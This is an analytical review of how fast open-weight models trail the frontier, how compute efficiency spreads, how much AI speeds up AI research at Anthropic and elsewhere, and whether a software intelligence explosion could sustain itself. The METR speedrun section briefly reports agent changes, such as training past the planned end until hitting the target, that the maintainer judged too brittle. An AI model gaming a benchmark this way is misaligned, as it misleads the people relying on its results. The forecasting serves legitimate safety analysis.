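Leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so a public model may not be the first to have a capability. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, at first only to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests it scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, far more than Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship publicly available model until June. Measuring from the first public model can therefore underestimate how long only a few organisations have a dangerous capability.

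Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. These effects are probably smaller than those of tuning and unreleased models, so a real-world lag of six months to a year for the best open-weight models is more plausible than the three or four months in the headlines.

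### Efficiency helps the leader too

Better efficiency doesn't necessarily let followers close the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. In simplified form, a developer who spends M dollars on training gets e × M effective operations, and a capability that needs X effective operations costs X/e dollars. As chips and methods improve, e rises, so the same budget buys more effective operations and the same capability costs less.

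- **Access effect.** As e rises, X/e falls, so more developers can afford a given capability.
- **Performance effect.** As e rises, e × M rises for every developer, so those with the most money can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

Suppose a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and the leader spends 100 times as much as the follower. If the leader scores 60, the follower scores 40. After compute efficiency rises 100-fold, the follower scores 60 and the leader 80. The follower can now do everything the leader could do before, but is still 20 points behind. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors may keep pioneering new capabilities even as older ones spread.

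This conclusion depends on everyone getting the same efficiency gains. The paper notes that they might not, because a leader can keep its methods secret and a shortage of data can limit what extra compute achieves. Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, an advantage the simple model leaves out. Capabilities can spread without any training by the follower, through paid access, published weights or theft. This helps explain why open-weight models can lag by months, while the formula gives a lag of years for a follower with a hundredth of the compute.

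### Do small and large models converge?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap eventually closes even if the leader's spending grows exponentially forever. They start with a scaling law for models trained with the best balance of size and data:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective training compute, and the loss L can't fall below 1.7. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every training run, while the leader starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If C₀ is the effective compute that both start with, the gap in loss after t years is

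ΔL = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must as well. It first widens, because the leader's term shrinks faster, and then narrows, because the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove while the follower is still improving. With $1,000 buying 10^20 operations, the figures are:

| Years since spending was equal | Leader's spending per run | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
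|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 (the peak) | 3.1 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 14 years |

The last column, which follows from the same growth rates, shows a serious limit to convergence. By year 10, the follower is less than half as far behind in loss as at the peak, but three times as far behind in time. Whether it has effectively caught up depends on whether the small remaining difference in loss matters.

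The timing also depends on the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' older value of 0.057 in place of 0.155, the gap would peak after about nine years instead of three.

#### Running a model on a fixed budget

The paper predicts much faster convergence for people who only want to run models. It assumes that the price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold a year, so each year a user with a fixed budget per token can run a model effectively 9 times larger. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model 9 times larger takes 81 times as much compute to train. Better training methods multiply this by 2.8, so the user's effective compute grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader. The user soon catches up and can run the best model available.

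The 227-fold figure is too high, as Gundlach and colleagues partly acknowledge, because falling prices already reflect better training methods. Reasoning models also write such long answers that a fixed budget per token no longer means a fixed budget per task.

The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best MMLU-Pro score over time. But when Gundlach and colleagues looked at parameter counts, the gap seemed constant or growing. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so models' scores would eventually converge even if their wider abilities did not.

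#### The choice of measure

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by all three original authors and two colleagues, addresses this problem. It proves that the gap between a leader and a fixed-budget follower always vanishes on a measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, under mild conditions, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. That function grows extremely slowly, and most of the unlimited measures the paper surveys grow faster.

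The leader's and follower's compute (C) both grow exponentially, but at different rates. Their log C values therefore grow linearly, and the difference between them increases by the same amount each year. A second logarithm is needed to make the difference level off.

| Measure | How it grows with compute | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | approaches 100% | vanishes |
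| Number of tenfold reductions in the error rate | log C | grows steadily |
| Length of task completed | a power of C | grows exponentially |

The same models can therefore move closer together on one measure and further apart on another. Suppose a follower makes an error on 1% of steps and the leader on 0.1%. They score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps, but the leader can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always gain from a larger model.

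Improving some important abilities beyond a certain level makes little difference. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people. Similarly, a dangerous capability may do most of its harm once models cross a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the steps of making a weapon. In such cases, how long trailing models take to reach the threshold matters more than how far behind the best models they are, because the threshold stays fixed while they catch up. In direct competition, however, even a tiny lead can be enough to win everything.

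Gundlach and colleagues raise further doubts about their own argument. They argue that models converge because they all approach the same limit, set by a fixed body of human text. That limit may not hold when developers use reinforcement learning and synthetic data to train models on new material. A small difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in an ability such as arithmetic, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on it.

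The follow-up also considers methods that work better at scale and methods that leaders keep secret. The first act like faster growth in the leader's spending, and the second slow the follower's progress. If the follower keeps improving at some exponential rate, both can delay convergence on a measure with an upper limit but not prevent it. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the leader may pull further ahead for a long time before the two converge.

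## How much AI already speeds up efficiency research

AI probably made efficiency research at Anthropic, the company with the best public evidence, about 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast in 2026. Figures based on how much code AI writes, or on researchers' own impressions, are often much higher. No published trend in training compute or prices clearly shows a speed-up yet.

### From lines of code to faster progress

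Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- the share of code that AI writes;
- the speed-up on a single task, such as writing a program or tuning a training run;
- the speed-up of a researcher's or team's whole output;
- the speed-up of efficiency progress, or how much faster the compute needed for a capability falls.

The share of code written by AI isn't very informative once it is high, because a share above half can't double, however much output grows. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, notes that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when each contributor produced 2.5 times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, each produced 8 times as much as in 2021 to 2024, more than triple the late-2025 level.

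Speeding up one task also speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 8 times as fast. A month's work then takes half a month for other tasks plus a sixteenth of a month for coding, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

Researchers can do somewhat better by changing what they do, for example by testing more ideas when code is cheap. Kwa models this with a standard formula from economics:

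output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that went into coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 0.5. If code grows 8-fold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This factor is between 2.75 and 2.91 for a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and AI that writes code faster doesn't give them more chips. Kwa uses a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. By that estimate, if each researcher's output rises 2.8 times and compute stays the same, efficiency progress speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

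The best models also improve because developers use more training compute. If better methods provide half of the usual yearly improvement and start arriving 1.8 times as fast, overall progress speeds up to 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.4 times the usual pace.

| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 |
| Efficiency progress | 1.8 |
| Overall capability progress | 1.4 |

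The 8-fold rise may be an overestimate, because AI can write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's model gives about twice the output per researcher, which means efficiency progress is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Researchers also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some of it is barely useful. But the calculation assumes AI doesn't help at all with reading, planning or interpreting results.

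Even a modest speed-up in research would matter, because it multiplies the exponent. If the compute needed for a capability had been falling 3-fold a year, research that went 1.8 times as fast would make it fall 3^1.8-fold, or about 7-fold, a year.

### What an improvement costs

Another approach is to give AI agents an efficiency problem and compare their results with what people achieve for the same money. In July 2026, METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget.

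To estimate the cost of human effort, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. These took about 140 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. This gave 10 hours per 1%, or 16 after METR corrected for the model's estimates being lower than the contestants'. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This is probably too low, because it leaves out much of the time people spend thinking and the earlier research they draw on.

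METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 high-end Nvidia chips, tools for running experiments in parallel, and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times.

The improvements from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so both models had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest and made training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and made training about 1% faster.

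The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and thought the project could accept about 70% of the ideas, but only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. By that standard Opus 4.8 contributed a usable 0.9%, which would cost about $2,250 in human labour. The main changes were small:

| Change | Agent | Time saved | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter training schedule, with a larger share for long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | good |
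| Fewer comparisons between distant tokens in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | about 0.6% | acceptable, but less general |
| Averaging the output layer's weights over recent steps | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | good |
| Faster loading of training text | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | good |
| Training past the planned end until the model hits the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | too brittle |
| Freezing part of the network just before the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | too brittle |

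The dollar figures depend on the price of human effort. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human effort, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's set-up was wasteful, with 70% to 90% of the money spent on experiments, but METR thinks a cheaper one would not have found much larger improvements. Agents tend to find the easy improvements early and then stall, so running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain.

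METR concludes that autonomous agents had minimal effect on progress in the speedrun by the time of the study. The study didn't test people working with agents, who may do much better than either alone. It also started from a record that already included some improvements found by AI, which left less for the agents to find.

#### Later models

Newer agents do better on a related problem. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun focused on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The agents started from a score of 3,290, and the human record is 2,600 (lower is better).

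| Model | Best score | Share of gap closed | Share after 24 hours | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 41% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 36% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 2,930 | 52% | 24% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 16% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 led partly because it ran for longer, but it was also ahead after 24 hours. No agent beat the human record, and matching an existing result is easier than improving on it, particularly if the model read about the methods in training. These results therefore show that the agents are improving rapidly, but they don't give a new expenditure horizon.

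#### Whether the gains hold at scale

There is little public evidence on whether improvements that AI finds in small models also help large ones. The speedrun's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and expected them to be less useful for other models. People have found speedrun improvements that transferred, most notably Muon, a now widely used optimiser.

The clearest gain AI has found at full scale is more modest. Google reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system, in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. METR warns that successes are more likely to be reported, so such reports can't show how often these searches succeed.

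### Clean tasks and real research

By November 2026, agents were doing very well on research tasks that a program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study, found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. It also measured models' time horizons, meaning how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest for a public model was 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

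These results don't contradict the expenditure study, because its agents worked on a program that dozens of enthusiasts had been improving for almost two years, whereas most benchmark tasks still have easy gains left.

Models were weaker where success depends on judgement. In one test, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Efficiency research also requires judgement, because someone has to decide which ideas deserve a large training run, and a mistake is expensive.

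Figures from inside OpenAI are much lower than METR's. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents there complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That implies a time horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's longest. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the sort of work that makes models cheaper to run. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Extrapolation adds some error, but real work is clearly harder for agents than the benchmarks are.

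### Trials and surveys

The newest randomised trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot on a single task. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

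Comparing work done with and without AI is becoming difficult. Kwa reports that many developers now prefer AI so strongly that METR could not run a proper trial in which some worked without it. In a survey METR used instead, engineers and researchers reported getting about twice as much done with AI.

METR's early-2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such answers. Experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models were far weaker then, and some developers had little experience with them, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026.

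In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median answer was 4 times the output without AI. Redwood Research asks in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question was and how long staff spent answering it, since neither was public. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

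### What the companies report

Anthropic's official estimates rose during the year. In April it said that AI's effect was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its overall progress. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible.

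METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

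According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

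These are estimates of capability progress, so they need converting into a speedup for methods. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to 1.72 times. If methods normally provide half of the improvement, they must now be improving 2.4 times as fast. The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives a speedup of 1.6 times for methods. These two results are the main basis for a range of 1.5 to 2.5.

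*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends the calculation to researcher productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, reasons that doubling the rate of capability progress requires methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive to achieve this. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, sustaining that pace may now require them to be about 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report that they are about 12 times as productive.

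Cotra's figure is far above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter. This may be partly because Anthropic's models improved between the two estimates and because Kwa counts only help with coding. But Cotra's method also squares any error in the starting figure. If capability progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of 2, methods need to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers need to be only about 3.2 times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff reports agree with Cotra's figure, but they have the same weakness as other surveys.

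OpenAI has published more about its researchers' activity than about their progress. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company said overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks.

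### Whether the trends show a speed-up

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, apparently when reasoning models arrived, but AI's help with research is only one possible cause. All three mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A new training method that people invented without AI's help could have produced the same acceleration.

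Another possible explanation is the size of a single model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic's Mythos might owe its jump in ability to an unusually large rise in training compute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the jump could account for all of the change if only public models are counted. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, about which outsiders know very little.

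The efficiency trends are even less informative. Scher's data on training compute end in September 2025, just before the acceleration METR measured. Roodman and Bye's recent estimate of how fast prices fall is slightly higher than that of Gundlach and colleagues, but the two estimates cover different tests. A doubling of the pace would also be hard to detect. It would turn a 3-fold yearly fall in training compute into a 9-fold one, and both are within Epoch AI's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

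The speedrun gives better evidence because its target and hardware stay fixed. METR's estimates of the labour behind each 1% improvement hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. AI could still have made contestants much more productive, since the two METR interviewed said good ideas were also getting harder to find, which may have cancelled out the gain. The labour estimates are probably too rough to tell.

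## Whether faster research would sustain itself

The speed-up at Anthropic could be a one-off gain, or it could lead to further speed-ups. In a strong enough software feedback loop, better methods would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find the next improvements sooner. Progress would then keep accelerating even if nobody added chips or staff, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the loop sustains itself only if research effort grows fast enough to make up for that.

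### The returns to research

Most studies use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. R is research effort, and δ sets the units. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as efficiency rises.

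While people do the research, research effort, R, grows only if companies hire more researchers. Once AI does it, R grows in proportion to efficiency, A, because doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

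Suppose a company has put in 1,000 researcher-years so far, and its AI systems now do the work of 1,000 researchers. The company doubles its cumulative effort in a year. If r is 1.5, that doubling raises efficiency by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, and the AI workforce grows by the same factor. The next doubling takes 2,000 researcher-years, which the larger workforce supplies in eight and a half months. If r is 0.75, the workforce grows only 1.7-fold, and the next doubling takes 14 months.

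The table follows the model for longer, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes three months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4th | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 7th | 12 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 10th | 24 months | 3 months | 11 days |
| All ten | 8.7 years | 2.5 years | 13 months |

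With r at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite within 15 months, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to stop it.

If r is below 1, the boost fades, but it can still be large. Suppose that efficiency has been rising 10-fold a year and that automating research makes progress ten times as fast at first. With r at 0.75, the pace would return to its old level only after efficiency had doubled ten times. By then, efficiency would have risen a thousandfold in a little over a year instead of three years.

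### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates of r. The estimates include some from two Forethought reports by Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, some from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and some from the Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

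| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort. This misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and are used in language models.

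They also tried a more direct method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The natural log of its compute spending grew by 1.3 a year (3.7-fold), and that of its staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold). Compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so total effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year. They put efficiency growth at 1.1 a year (3-fold), and dividing this by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so the true r may be higher.

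The estimate of r depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. With the other inputs unchanged, Gundlach's rate of 2.2-fold a year for small training runs gives an r of 0.7, and the working figure of 10-fold a year for catch-up progress gives 2.0. An r of 2.0 is probably too high for a leader, which has no stronger model to learn from.

Another problem is that Jones wrote the model for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply effort many times over in a few years. The model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, which implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI, but Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little.

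### Whether experiments need more chips

Automating research adds plenty of labour but no chips for experiments, so whether faster research sustains itself depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, extra labour achieves less and less, and progress reaches a maximum speed.

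Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case, with compute held fixed:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r is above 1 |
| exactly 1 | r is above 1 divided by labour's share of research, or about 3 |
| below 1 | ideas get easier to find, not harder |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. The middle case is already demanding. Ho and Whitfill apply the middle case by dividing their estimates of r by three, which puts all the central values below 1.

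Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the companies should have bought much more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate was 2.58.

But an experiment close in size to the largest models needs more compute as those models grow. When the pair counted the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

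Neither figure is strong evidence. The data cover only 27 company-years, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always spends a third as much compute on research as on training. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-size experiments stays constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The one-third ratio may also be far off, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs. The more optimistic result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89.

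#### Replies to the objection

Davidson takes on the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other industries put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. If labour and compute have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| σ | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
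| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson finds the lower limits hard to believe. Unlimited superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every piece of software, none of which has an equivalent in a washing machine factory. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital only changed about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

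Another reply is that if methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and σ would hardly matter. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and better methods don't reduce the compute those need. Davidson responds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen over the past decade, yet progress didn't slow.

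That is a good argument against a strict limit, but companies were also hiring quickly and buying more chips throughout the decade, so it doesn't show what labour alone could do. Small experiments also can't easily reveal a method that helps only in large training runs, and most of the benefit of switching to Transformers appeared only at that scale.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which means compute would hold back the later stages of an explosion more than the early ones. But in the table, 1,000 times the labour gives less than a third as much speed-up with a σ of 0.83 as with a σ of 1.

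In practice, hardware won't stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add to the software loop. The economic loop is slower, because companies have to build data centres and find power for them. It also favours companies that can raise the money.

### Cheaper tasks and new tasks

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

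- capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all;
- efficiency, the amount of work that AI does per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

This definition counts a model that writes better code at the same cost as more efficient rather than more capable. It assumes that doing one task very well is worth as much as doing it adequately at a lower cost.

An explosion needs fast progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. At the paper's central value of σ = 0.61, where σ here measures how easily one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most sixfold, however efficient it becomes. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks and gains no additional AI labour.

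#### The two estimates

Each kind of progress has its own returns parameter, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four published rates. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that the inference compute needed for a given science score falls 3.2-fold a year. That estimate is based on the prices of open-weight models. The other half goes to two estimates of training efficiency, one for language models and one for image recognition, and to the small part of Gundlach and colleagues' historical gain that doesn't depend on scale. The combined rate is 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or 2.5-fold. Research staff at leading companies grew by 0.86 a year in the same terms, so the returns to efficiency are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

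For capability, the paper starts from the length of task that AI can complete, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. It attributes 46% of that growth to better methods and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining research work. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the threshold. But the 60% estimate depends on how common very long tasks are, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

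Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

According to the paper, 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

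Other price data show how uncertain that rate is. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold yearly fall in prices, divided by 1.3 for cheaper hardware, would raise the returns to efficiency to 2.7. If hardware has become much better at running models, the remaining fall is only 2-fold, which would lower the returns to 0.8. Counting compute for experiments as a research input would also lower them to 0.8. Tadepalli leaves this compute out of the main calculation but names it as one of the biggest possible bottlenecks.

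#### What it means for small models

Small models catch up when existing tasks take less compute, which is what Tadepalli means by efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires fast efficiency progress, so it would also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities at an accelerating rate. But in 37% of the simulations, capability improves quickly while efficiency lags. The leading models could then do new kinds of work, while the compute needed for old kinds would fall at a more ordinary pace.

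Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to prevent an explosion should limit efficiency progress. Tadepalli calculates that, at the central estimate, lowering its returns by about 6% would be enough. Such a limit would also slow the progress that lets small models catch up.

### Improvements that depend on scale

The loop would have to run on fixed hardware, but much past progress came from methods that helped more as developers used more compute. Forethought shows that this can make an explosion either more or less likely.

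The argument against self-sustaining research is that past rates of efficiency improvement overstate what researchers can achieve without more compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but only every 13 months for a training run fixed at 10^18 operations. If research effort grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, as at OpenAI, the slower doubling lowers r from 1.03 to 0.56. Even the 13-month doubling time depends almost entirely on the switch to Transformers, which developers can't repeat.

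The case for faster research sustaining itself is that larger training runs may make new methods worth finding. A method that cuts the compute needed 3-fold today might cut it 100-fold in far larger training runs. It would also be easier to discover at that scale, because even a crude version would clearly beat a well-tuned older method. A feedback loop in AI research that began when training runs had reached 10^32 operations could therefore use many improvements that don't work at today's scale, so past progress would be a poor guide to its speed.

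Measurements support the case against, though they come from small models. The case in favour depends on methods that nobody has found yet, so it justifies wider uncertainty about r more than a higher estimate.

### How close the loop is now

AI doesn't have to do all the research for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in capability must add to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

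1. They take efficiency and research effort as both growing 3-fold a year, so r is 1.
2. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score.
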